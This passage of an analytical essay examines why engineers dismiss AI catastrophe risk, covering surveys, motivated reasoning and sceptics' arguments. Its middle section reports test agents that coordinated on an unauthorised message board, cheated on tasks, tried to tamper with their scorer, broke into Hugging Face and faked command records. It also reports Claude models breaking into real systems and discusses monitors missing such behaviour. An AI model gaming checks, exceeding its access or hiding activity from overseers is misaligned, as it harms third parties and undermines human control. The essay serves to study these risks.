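| What it adds | Consciousness, hatred, missiles, robot soldiers, a war that people might win | A faulty reward, a reason to avoid shutdown, hidden copies, dependence on one system |
| What it leaves out | Where the machine's aim came from, why nobody could switch it off, what people did to prevent it | Why the company's tests missed the problem, why there was no backup, how the failure could spread to the rest of the world |

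Every detail lowers the probability of the story that contains it. Suppose the plain warning has a 5% chance of coming true, and the film plot adds four details, each with a one in ten chance given the ones before. The film plot then has a 1 in 200,000 chance. An engineer would be right to consider it almost impossible, but ruling it out would lower the chance of the plain warning only from 5% to about 4.9995%. The engineering failure is also much less likely than the plain warning, because it is one of many ways people could lose control.

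The evidence suggests that people would reject the film plot more often than the engineering failure, even if the film plot left them slightly more worried. The Norwich viewers objected to events that broke what they knew about the world, and a computer that wakes up full of hatred does the same. The killer-robots experiment suggests that strange details would do more damage than the label, at least among the American public. Some people would still see the engineering failure as a bug that a competent team could fix, as LeCun saw the incidents of summer 2026.

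No published study appears to have tested whether a science-fiction label lowers belief in AI catastrophe among technical people. The closest is the 2025 survey of 111 experts in which Field randomly assigned one of four short readings: Stuart Russell's summary of the case for worry, a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that dealt mainly with other technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. The readings had no clear effect, but each group can have had only about 28 people, and none carried a science-fiction label.

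*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used a design that would suit the missing test. Participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a packet of articles that described it in either human-like or plain language. Another group read articles about severe risks to society, so the researchers could check whether one reading session can shift opinion at all. A researcher could give engineers the story about the power grid, labelled as science fiction for half of them, and compare the probabilities they gave before and after reading it. If the label's effect were about as large as the rise in concern in Norwich, a fifth of a standard deviation, the test would need roughly 400 engineers in each group.

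## Do reputation and group loyalty shape the judgement?

Reputation has probably affected what AI researchers say about catastrophe more than what they privately believe. For decades, a researcher who speculated about superhuman machines risked looking like a salesman or a crank. Yet when researchers in a 2022 survey guessed how many of their colleagues thought an AI catastrophe plausible, their average guess was almost exactly right. Loyalty and money can also bias judgement, making some people more alarmed and others less.

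### The AI winters

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The field failed to keep promises like this one, and governments and companies cut its funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Researchers call these periods AI winters.

Conitzer (2026), a computer scientist who applies game theory to AI, writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the AI winters left academics wary of talk about the future. He recalls a 2017 meeting at Asilomar in California of people from the technology industry, academic AI researchers like himself, and futurists. A woman sat down next to him and asked, "So when do you think the intelligence explosion will happen?" His first thought was "Whoa, at least buy me a drink first!" The futurists argued from very abstract frameworks, while the academics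 preferred rigorous results they could show today.

That preference is reasonable, because nobody could check most of the futurists' claims. But a claim that nobody can test yet may still be likely. Warnings about superintelligence rest on the same prediction as the old promises, that machines will one day outdo people at everything, so people who learned to distrust the promises would tend to distrust the warnings too. Researchers also risk more embarrassment by warning too early, when few others agree, than by wrongly saying nothing, when many others have also stayed silent.

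If the AI winters made researchers less worried about catastrophe, those who lived through them should worry less than younger ones. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, seniority made little difference to how worried researchers were. Professors may have passed their attitude on to their students, in which case the comparison would miss the effect. Geoffrey Hinton, who kept working on neural networks when they were out of fashion, is now among the most alarmed researchers.

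Shortly before the present boom, many researchers still expected another AI winter. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a May and June 2022 survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Of those surveyed, 30% expected funding and jobs in the field to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, and 62% expected this within 30 years.

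Conitzer thinks the old groups are now less distinct. He says academics are still a bit more cautious about the future, but AI can already do so much that they need less speculation to discuss it. He finds it very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say is beyond AI for years. Before deep learning, he writes, researchers kept finding that their methods worked less well than they had hoped, but recently they have found that some work much better.

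Some of his colleagues now say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, yet they seem to live as they did before. Dislike of speculation can't be the only reason for calm, because these researchers have accepted a prediction that used to sound speculative.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

People can keep quiet about a belief because they wrongly think few others share it. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what most other members believe. It could make AI catastrophe seem like a fringe concern in a profession where many people privately took it seriously.

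Michael and colleagues designed their survey to detect mistakes like this. They worried, for example, that a young researcher might avoid an important topic, wrongly believing that colleagues didn't value it. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. The researchers averaged the guesses, counting each band as its midpoint.

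| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP should make more use of insights from other sciences | 82% | 53% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
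| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

The first row shows something close to pluralistic ignorance, since respondents thought the field was evenly split on a view that only one in six held. They were collectively right that about a third of their colleagues considered catastrophe plausible. But they underestimated by 16 points how many colleagues expected AI to transform society, so they may have thought the field took the stakes less seriously than it did.

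The average guess in the survey was accurate because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but individual guesses were off by about 20 points on average. The people who said they were completely confident did worst. Some researchers could therefore have thought that worry was much rarer than it was and kept quiet.

The catastrophe question also drew many complaints. Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than all-out nuclear war. Others objected to the phrase "decisions made by AI" because they attribute every such decision to the people who built and deployed the system. Michael and colleagues caution that answers may partly signal whether respondents side with or against what they take to be the received wisdom or a familiar camp. Someone who thought the question came from people who fear AI takeover might have disagreed to distance themselves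 from that group.

Three quarters of this small sample followed or posted on Twitter, where researchers argue about AGI, so they may have known their colleagues' opinions better than most. They also answered about half a year before ChatGPT launched, so the survey can't show how well researchers understand one another now. John Schulman's reason for signing the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development suggests he thought people were still unsure of one another's views.

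### When knowledge drives people apart

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, used climate change to test whether technical training protects people from group loyalty. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and gave them a quiz on basic science and 14 mathematical word problems. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried, with correlations of −0.05 for scientific knowledge and −0.09 for numerical skill. If people underrate climate change because the science is hard, those with higher scores should have been more worried.

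Values mattered far more than quiz scores. People who favoured social hierarchy and disliked collective interference with individuals gave climate change an average risk of 3.15, while people with egalitarian and communal values gave it 7.4. Higher quiz scores went with slightly more concern in the egalitarian group (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less in the hierarchical group (−0.12), so the gap was widest among the highest scorers. This widening was small compared with the gap, since each correlation accounts for only about 1% of the variation in concern within its group. Kahan and colleagues found the same widening for nuclear power.

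Kahan and colleagues think people adopt their friends' views on climate change because a person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate but a large effect on friendships. Colleagues may avoid an oil-refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming, or an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Both are personally better off believing what their friends believe, and people who reason well are better at finding evidence for those beliefs. Psychologists call this identity-protective reasoning. Kahan and colleagues offered it as a provisional explanation that still needed to be tested in experiments.

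Five years later, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the pattern on six topics in a large national survey and found it on stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change. Each step towards the conservative end of the political scale reduced the odds of accepting evolution by roughly a further 24% among people with a science education, compared with people without one. The climate result rested on only 141 respondents. On nanotechnology and genetically modified food, more education did not go with a wider gap. Those topics were also controversial, but had not become part of the wider conflict between political and religious groups.

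Drummond and Fischhoff pointed out that overconfidence could produce the same pattern. Earlier studies had found similar gaps among people who only thought they knew a lot about science. Someone who has taken a few science courses may feel surer of an opinion and state it more strongly, without using any skill to defend it.

The best-known experiment on this question, which Kahan and others published after the climate study, has not held up well. Participants read a table about gun control that was easy to misread. Suppose crime fell in 220 of 300 cities that banned handguns, and in 105 of 130 cities that didn't. The ban seems to work if the reader compares 220 with 105, but crime fell in 73% of the cities with a ban and 81% of those without one. People with better numerical skills usually avoid this mistake, but in the original experiment their advantage disappeared when the correct answer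 went against their politics.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side, but numerical skill helped equally whether or not it did. On gun control, the original topic, this bias was clear only in the less numerate half of participants. They also list ten earlier attempts by other teams to replicate the original result, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results.

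This failure undermines the claim that skilled reasoners use their skill to protect their group. The gaps in the two surveys remain, because the surveys measured people's opinions and not their ability to read a table. A later pair of studies, *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, also found that people's judgements of invented evidence favoured what they already believed, but could not determine whether numerical skill made this worse. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* explains that researchers still disagree over whether partisan bias comes from protecting an identity or from the two sides knowing different things. An engineer who has spent ten years reading machine-learning papers and a colleague who has spent them reading about AI safety could disagree only because they know different things.

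### Does this happen with AI?

Americans used to be less politically divided over AI than over climate change, and in that respect AI resembled genetically modified food. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general between 2023 and 2025. People viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought AI scientists' work was having unintended consequences. But ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that political ideology explained only 2–7% of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists.

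Views on AI may be becoming more partisan. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes evidence that North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow party lines. The split between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's September 2026 poll is consistent with this.

For technical people, the groups that matter are probably professional ones. A machine-learning professor whose colleagues laugh at "doomers" loses standing by worrying about AI, and an AI safety researcher whose friends all worry loses standing by being calm. Kahan's argument fits them both, since neither has much influence over what happens. It fits less well inside a frontier AI company, where a senior engineer's mistaken belief could affect everyone.

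If people reason to protect their group identity, knowledge should push the two camps apart, and the best-informed sceptics should be the least worried. The available data can't test this. Field found a weak link between knowledge and worry, but across all respondents, without comparing sceptics by how well they knew the arguments. A researcher could ask engineers which community they feel part of, test their knowledge of the arguments on both sides, and see whether the gap between the communities' estimates of the risk grows with knowledge.

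People who worry about AI catastrophe have group loyalties too. A reader of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* complained on the Effective Altruism Forum about an "echo chambre" effect. The reader said the organisers had invited people partly for already sharing a set of ideas, given them memos by the group's most central members, polled them, and presented the result as the opinion of the field's leaders. The reader guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

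Conitzer's account of an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, describes some resistance to this kind of pressure. His working group had to list conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems design their own successors. One member refused to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others agreed only after assurances that nobody had rigged the exercise to reach a particular answer.

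Each side also accuses the other of bias. Koçak and colleagues extracted arguments from podcast debates, including the claim that researchers censor themselves or deny the risk because it is unsettling. One speaker on the opposite side argued that talk of extinction reflects men's anxiety about losing status. Either charge could be true of some people without making a catastrophe more or less likely.

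### Are the warnings advertising?

Many sceptics think AI companies talk about danger to sell their products or shape the law. Andrew Lensen, who lectures on AI at Victoria University of Wellington, described "two polarised views" in September 2026, that AI will make humanity extinct or that it is all hype. *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should be a bit sceptical, since technology leaders may be promoting the extinction story for marketing, profit and protection from new competitors. Lensen also said he would love to see a global agreement to slow AI down, so a person can suspect the companies' motives and still want the policy they ask for.

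The companies could certainly gain from a slowdown in AI research. According to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), a slowdown could delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence. Costly safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller and Chinese rivals. A pause would also let the companies concentrate on profit, and give them an excuse if their models stopped improving.

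Some of the companies' statements would be odd advertising, though. Conitzer doubts that any company would choose to market its product by how much damage it can do, and he has the impression that many of the employees who speak out are sincere. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into the live systems of real organisations. That would hardly reassure a customer deciding whether to let Claude into its network. Still, a company might prefer to announce such incidents before somebody else does.

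A self-interested warning from an AI company is evidence of safety only if the company would be less likely to give it when the danger was real. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and is certain that executives have a motive to warn of it. The engineer thinks there is a 90% chance they would warn if the danger were real and a 60% chance if it weren't. The warning then multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, which raises the estimate to about 7%. If the executives would be equally likely to warn either way, the warning is worthless as evidence and the estimate stays at 5%.

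Outsiders can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch, and it did so after a single prompt with no detailed instructions. When he asked for improvements, it tried many and seemed to have some success. The new model was tiny and poor, so the trial shows that AI can carry out many of the steps by itself, but not that it can build a successor better than itself.

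### Who gains from staying calm?

People who earn their living from AI have an obvious reason to believe it is safe. Companies have even larger sums at stake. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, while preparing to go public. They argue that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down.

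People seem to judge their own part of the profession favourably. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 82% of academics but 58% of people in industry agreed that private firms had too much influence over the field. On the question about catastrophe, Michael and colleagues singled out women (46%) and members of under-represented minorities (53%) as more likely to agree, but mentioned no gap between industry and academia. The 2023 AI Impacts survey found the same median estimate in both sectors. If salaries make researchers less worried, the effect is too small or too uneven to appear in these surveys.

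Some staff at AI companies are very worried and stay in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether its safety methods hold up under pressure, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He has said that the company doesn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Self-interest might affect what people in this position believe about their own work, rather than about the danger. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can keep a well-paid job with a clear conscience by believing, perhaps correctly, that the work makes the outcome safer or that less careful people would otherwise do it.

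Hinton and Bengio have both described what kept them from worrying sooner, and their reasons differ. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. That was a judgement about timing, much like Ng's remark about Mars, and we don't need loyalty or pride to explain it.

Bengio gave a more personal reason that year in an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He said it is hard on a researcher's ego to accept that decades of work might be very dangerous to humanity. He hadn't wanted to think about it too much, and he suspected the same was true of others.

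Both men were looking back after changing their minds, which tends to make people find fault with their old reasons. Bengio's account is good evidence that this kind of reluctance exists, because he had no obvious reason to invent something unflattering about himself. It is much weaker evidence about colleagues such as LeCun, who has argued about the risk in public for years and has almost certainly thought about it.

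## When is the dismissal a reasoned judgement?

Explaining why someone holds a belief does not show that the belief is false. An engineer who called AI catastrophe science fiction before hearing any argument for it may still be right that it is very unlikely. Someone who expects catastrophe because of dread, vivid films and worried colleagues may also be right.

If someone would have held the same opinion whether the risk was large or small, that opinion is not evidence about the risk's size. The same is true of a warning that a company would have given either way. The reasons behind the opinion are still worth checking.

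In a 2025 philosophical paper, Torben Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three sceptical arguments that are common in the press: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the real danger lies in human failings, and that people will have many chances to intervene before a catastrophe. Technical sceptics also say that there is no record from which to estimate the probability of catastrophe, that the case for worry is a long chain of speculation, and that institutions slow every technology down.

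### No record to count from

Dismissal can be a reasoned judgement when it rests on the lack of data behind estimates of the risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash because they have data on millions of crashes, but nobody has data on AI takeovers. This objection applies even to a 5% estimate, unlike the Pascal's mugging objection, which is about giving too much weight to tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

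But a missing record doesn't justify a low estimate either. A rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives an event that hasn't happened in n trials a 1 in n + 2 chance of happening on the next. If we count electricity, nuclear power, the internet and 17 other major technologies as 20 trials, none of which ended humanity, the rule gives the next one a 1 in 22 chance of doing so, or about 4.5%. With 1,000 such technologies, the chance falls to about 0.1%. We would need about 10 million to reach Ng's one in 10 million.

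Laplace's rule is crude because it puts the chance at 50% before any trials. A sceptic can fairly answer that we know why bicycles could never have killed everyone, but that answer relies on understanding how bicycles work. Justifying a low estimate for AI would require a similar understanding of AI.

Engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened. The official American study of reactor accidents, for example, did this by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, such as how often training produces a system with harmful aims or how often supervisors notice. Data on small AI failures could eventually provide them.

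Governments have to decide how to respond to AI risks before they have conclusive data. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A government can't tell which mistake would be worse just from the lack of a record of AI catastrophe.

### Long chains of argument

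Suppose a forecast depends on ten claims, each 80% likely if the earlier ones are true. Every claim sounds likely, but the chance that all ten are true is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Researchers who remember the AI winters have seen many plausible forecasts fail.

This is a reason to doubt any one detailed story, but people could lose control of AI in many ways. If there were five independent routes to disaster, each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%.

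Staying safe can also require a long series of successes. If people have a 99% chance of keeping control each year, their chance of keeping it for 30 years is 0.99^30, or about 74%. The sceptic can reply that people usually survive their mistakes with a technology and correct them, so they don't need to succeed every year. Both calculations therefore depend on whether people could recover after losing control of an AI system, a point on which LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed.

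### The break-in at Hugging Face

Until recently, much of the case for worry rested on theory. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents instead used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

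Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. But they had read the paper describing the test and wrongly concluded that an automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They spent days trying to fool or tamper with the scorer, and their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to find out how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

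OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and partly blamed its own training, which had sometimes rewarded cheating. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The incident is hard to reconcile with the simplest tool view, that AI does only what people ask. Nobody told the agents to attack another company, and one agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". Some agents collected access and passwords that were useless for their own tasks but might help the group, much as instrumental convergence predicts. But some agents were not trying to keep running at any cost, since they deliberately ended their own runs to let others learn how the scorer responded.

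The incident also tests the argument that people will have many chances to intervene. One OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Rebuilding the damaged system erased the board, and by 8 July the agents had started another. A security alert led staff to begin stopping the tests on 19 July. People regained control, as sceptics would expect, but only after missing several chances.

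Nobody was hurt, and the agents were poor at hiding what they did. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, but these were small trials that investigators could easily spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The investigation was limited to data that OpenAI supplied, almost all of it from one week, and the agreement with OpenAI excluded any assessment of its safeguards. The investigators used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in their analysis and were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. The same model had accounted for about 5% of the activity in the attack.

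Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", Platformer reported. Cotra feared that another jump in the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead them to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. That fear is reasonable, but the 50% is not a measurement, because nobody knows what the full path to a takeover looks like.

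Some sceptics objected to how others retold the story. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, criticised a viral post by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. Marcus quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who called Patel's summary "dangerously misleading" but accepted that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things". Both Marcus and Seth accepted the main facts but disputed the language.

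### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument that institutions will slow AI down is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to transform society, but they object to treating it as a separate, superintelligent species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) later explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

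Before a new technology changes the world, researchers have to invent a method, developers have to turn it into products, and people have to reorganise their work around those products. The last stage is usually the slowest. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign them around electric motors. Managers and regulators are most cautious where mistakes can kill, so an AI system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone gave it a dangerous job.

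This argument doesn't depend on AI staying weak, so impressive test results can't refute it. Other sceptics rely on progress being slow, and their argument is harder to defend. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
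| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
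| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on economic output and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. One reason for the errors was that test scores tend to grow exponentially. A score that has doubled from 2% to 4% is more likely to rise next to 8% than to 6%.

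The results give Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because AI's abilities have advanced quickly while the wider economy has barely changed. But people have adopted AI faster than forecasters expected, and economic effects would lag behind new abilities even if very large effects were coming.

The most alarming forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI develops from a fully automated programmer into a superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's creators, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. At 65%, superintelligence would arrive between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected it to take longer because they thought computing power and research staff would grow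 more slowly.

Todd, who wrote in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, chose which forecasts to examine, though the list includes Todd's own mistakes. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction in the same way, and people who predict test scores well may not be good at predicting disasters. Still, in 2022 superforecasters gave the lowest median estimate of extinction from AI, 0.38%. If they thought extinction was unlikely because they expected slow progress, their estimate deserves less trust now.

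The Hugging Face incident is a more direct problem for the normal-technology argument. No manager had decided that the agents were reliable enough to use outside a test, so a careful process for adopting AI could not have stopped them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accepted much of this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity.

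They still think that most of their framework has held up. They think known methods of control would have prevented the incident, but that controlling more capable agents will require new research. They would spend extra money on controlling agents before giving them the right aims, and they want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. They also think that dangerous behaviour will become obvious, as it did this time, while it is still far from causing serious harm.

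That last claim matters most for catastrophe, but the incident only partly supports it. People can count only the misbehaviour they discover, so the known cases will tend to involve agents that hide it badly. If more capable agents hid it better, people could stop seeing warnings while the danger remained.

### A mathematician's case against alarm

Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician who studies black holes, published one of the most detailed recent sceptical arguments, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, in October 2026. Much of it concerns the future of mathematics, but Klainerman (2026) also argues that fears of extinction are "widely exaggerated". Klainerman accepts that AI has made extraordinary advances in mathematics but denies that these bring a self-improving superintelligence close.

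Klainerman distinguishes several kinds of self-improvement. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but people had designed its learning method. Newer systems can rewrite parts of their own software and become better at rewriting it, though people still set their goals and the tests that measure success. Nobody has shown a system whose general intelligence keeps accelerating without human direction.

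Klainerman compares this with attempts to create life in the laboratory. Over about 70 years, chemists have made many of the components of a cell, but nobody has made them work together to keep a new cell alive. Researchers may likewise succeed with the parts of self-improvement without producing a process that sustains itself.

The comparison is a good reason not to assume that the last step will be easy. But an AI system could become dangerous even if it needed people to improve it. Companies could keep supplying it with chips, electricity and new ideas, as they do now, until it was too capable for them to control. Klainerman's evidence is therefore more relevant to a sudden intelligence explosion than to a gradual loss of control.

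Klainerman also doubts that AI can produce revolutionary ideas. Training rewards a system for getting closer to a goal that people have set, and it's hard to say what goal would have led one to invent calculus or quantum mechanics. Language models also learn from finished papers, which leave out most of the thinking behind them. On this view, a program could solve famous problems without creating a new field.

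Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and to propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible. Their disagreement can at least be checked, because mathematicians will be able to see whether they start building on definitions that AI proposed.

Even if Klainerman is right about creativity, the conclusion about extinction doesn't follow. An AI system wouldn't have to invent a new science to break into computers, mislead its supervisors or copy itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found and used previously unreported flaws without needing a scientific revolution. Klainerman's doubts about machine consciousness matter even less, because Dafoe and Russell's case for worry doesn't depend on machines being conscious.

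Klainerman is closer to the worried side than the phrase "widely exaggerated" suggests. The paper counts failures of control among the dangers that need immediate attention, and attributes the fear of a superintelligence escaping to the ambition to build one. Klainerman would prefer that companies build powerful tools instead, as would many people who fear extinction.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

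The argument that talk of extinction is a distraction has three premises. People have limited attention, talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms, and present harms deserve it more. Even if all three are true, they don't show how likely extinction is.

The second premise is a factual claim, and experiments on the public have found little evidence for it. The third is easy to defend if the chance of catastrophe is one in 10 million, and much harder if it is 5%.

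A narrower version of the complaint is more convincing. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents that attacked Hugging Face "rogue". A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating. If they focus on the model's behaviour rather than the test environment and managers' decisions, they may end up making OpenAI's defence for it.

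This is a good argument about blame, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. A company can be responsible for an accident caused by a machine it couldn't control, and a regulator would have more reason to act if the machine were hard to control. The incident also makes present and future harms harder to separate, because the victim was a real company in 2026 and investigators were studying the same behaviour that worries people who fear a takeover.

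### Tests for a reasoned dismissal

A sceptic who has thought about AI catastrophe should be able to state the argument for it in a form its supporters would accept, not just reject a film plot. Klainerman explains self-improvement well, tracing the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 to the writer Vernor Vinge and describing how it is meant to work. The paper is weaker on making AI follow human intentions. Klainerman asks whose values the machine should adopt, and calls it absurd to expect a machine to settle humanity's moral disagreements. That question matters, but a company has a more basic problem if it can't stop its agents from attacking strangers.

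The sceptic should also be able to name evidence that would change their mind and that people could see before a catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan set a good example by listing what they had got wrong. Other sceptics have replaced one reason with another when events undermined the first. That isn't always evasion, since a belief can rest on several independent reasons, but losing one should usually make a person a little less confident.

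People who are worried should pass the same test. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious incident in the coming year. If an incident would raise their estimate to 12%, a year without one should lower it to 8%, so that the average remains 10%. Someone who becomes more worried after every incident but no calmer after a quiet year is not learning from the evidence.

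Finally, people should apply the same standard to claims they like. An engineer who rejects forecasts of catastrophe as speculation may still repeat forecasts that AI will cure cancer or double economic growth. If hospitals and regulators will slow the harms, they will probably slow the cures too. People who worry about catastrophe can be just as selective, for instance by trusting company leaders when they warn of danger but suspecting their motives when they promise to manage it.

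Someone who fails these tests may still be right. Most engineers have no time to work through the arguments and can reasonably rely on people who have studied the question. But relying on experts wouldn't lead them to call AI catastrophe science fiction, because the typical AI researcher in 2023 put the chance at 5% or 10%. To get a much lower estimate from experts, an engineer would have to trust LeCun over Hinton, and would need to look at their arguments to have good grounds for that choice.

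## What has changed technical people's minds, and how should such risks be explained?

No study has shown that a text, a talk or a debate reliably changes technical people's minds about AI catastrophe. Short readings hardly changed AI experts' views, and forecasters barely changed theirs after eight weeks of debate. An hour of conversation does seem to have changed some researchers' views. Most research on explaining severe dangers is about smoking, vaccines or the climate, so advice on explaining AI catastrophe to engineers has to combine evidence from those fields with judgement.

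### A short reading

Field had AI experts rate the same nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three of the texts were warnings and the fourth was an ordinary news article. Afterwards the experts were slightly less inclined to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance and was similar for all four texts.

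Only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past the reading, which leaves about 22 in each group. With groups that small, the experiment was likely to detect a difference in final answers only if two groups ended about one point apart on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading makes the test more sensitive, but it could still have missed a shift of a few tenths of a point. Field suggested that experts hold settled worldviews and may defend them. That may be true, but an experiment this small would probably have given the same result even if the readings had a modest effect.

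The experts' comments are more informative than their ratings. They found Stuart Russell's summary the most convincing of the four texts. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said the writer had extended a line on a graph as if trends never stop. Both objections are to how the writer argued, and a more careful writer could have avoided them.

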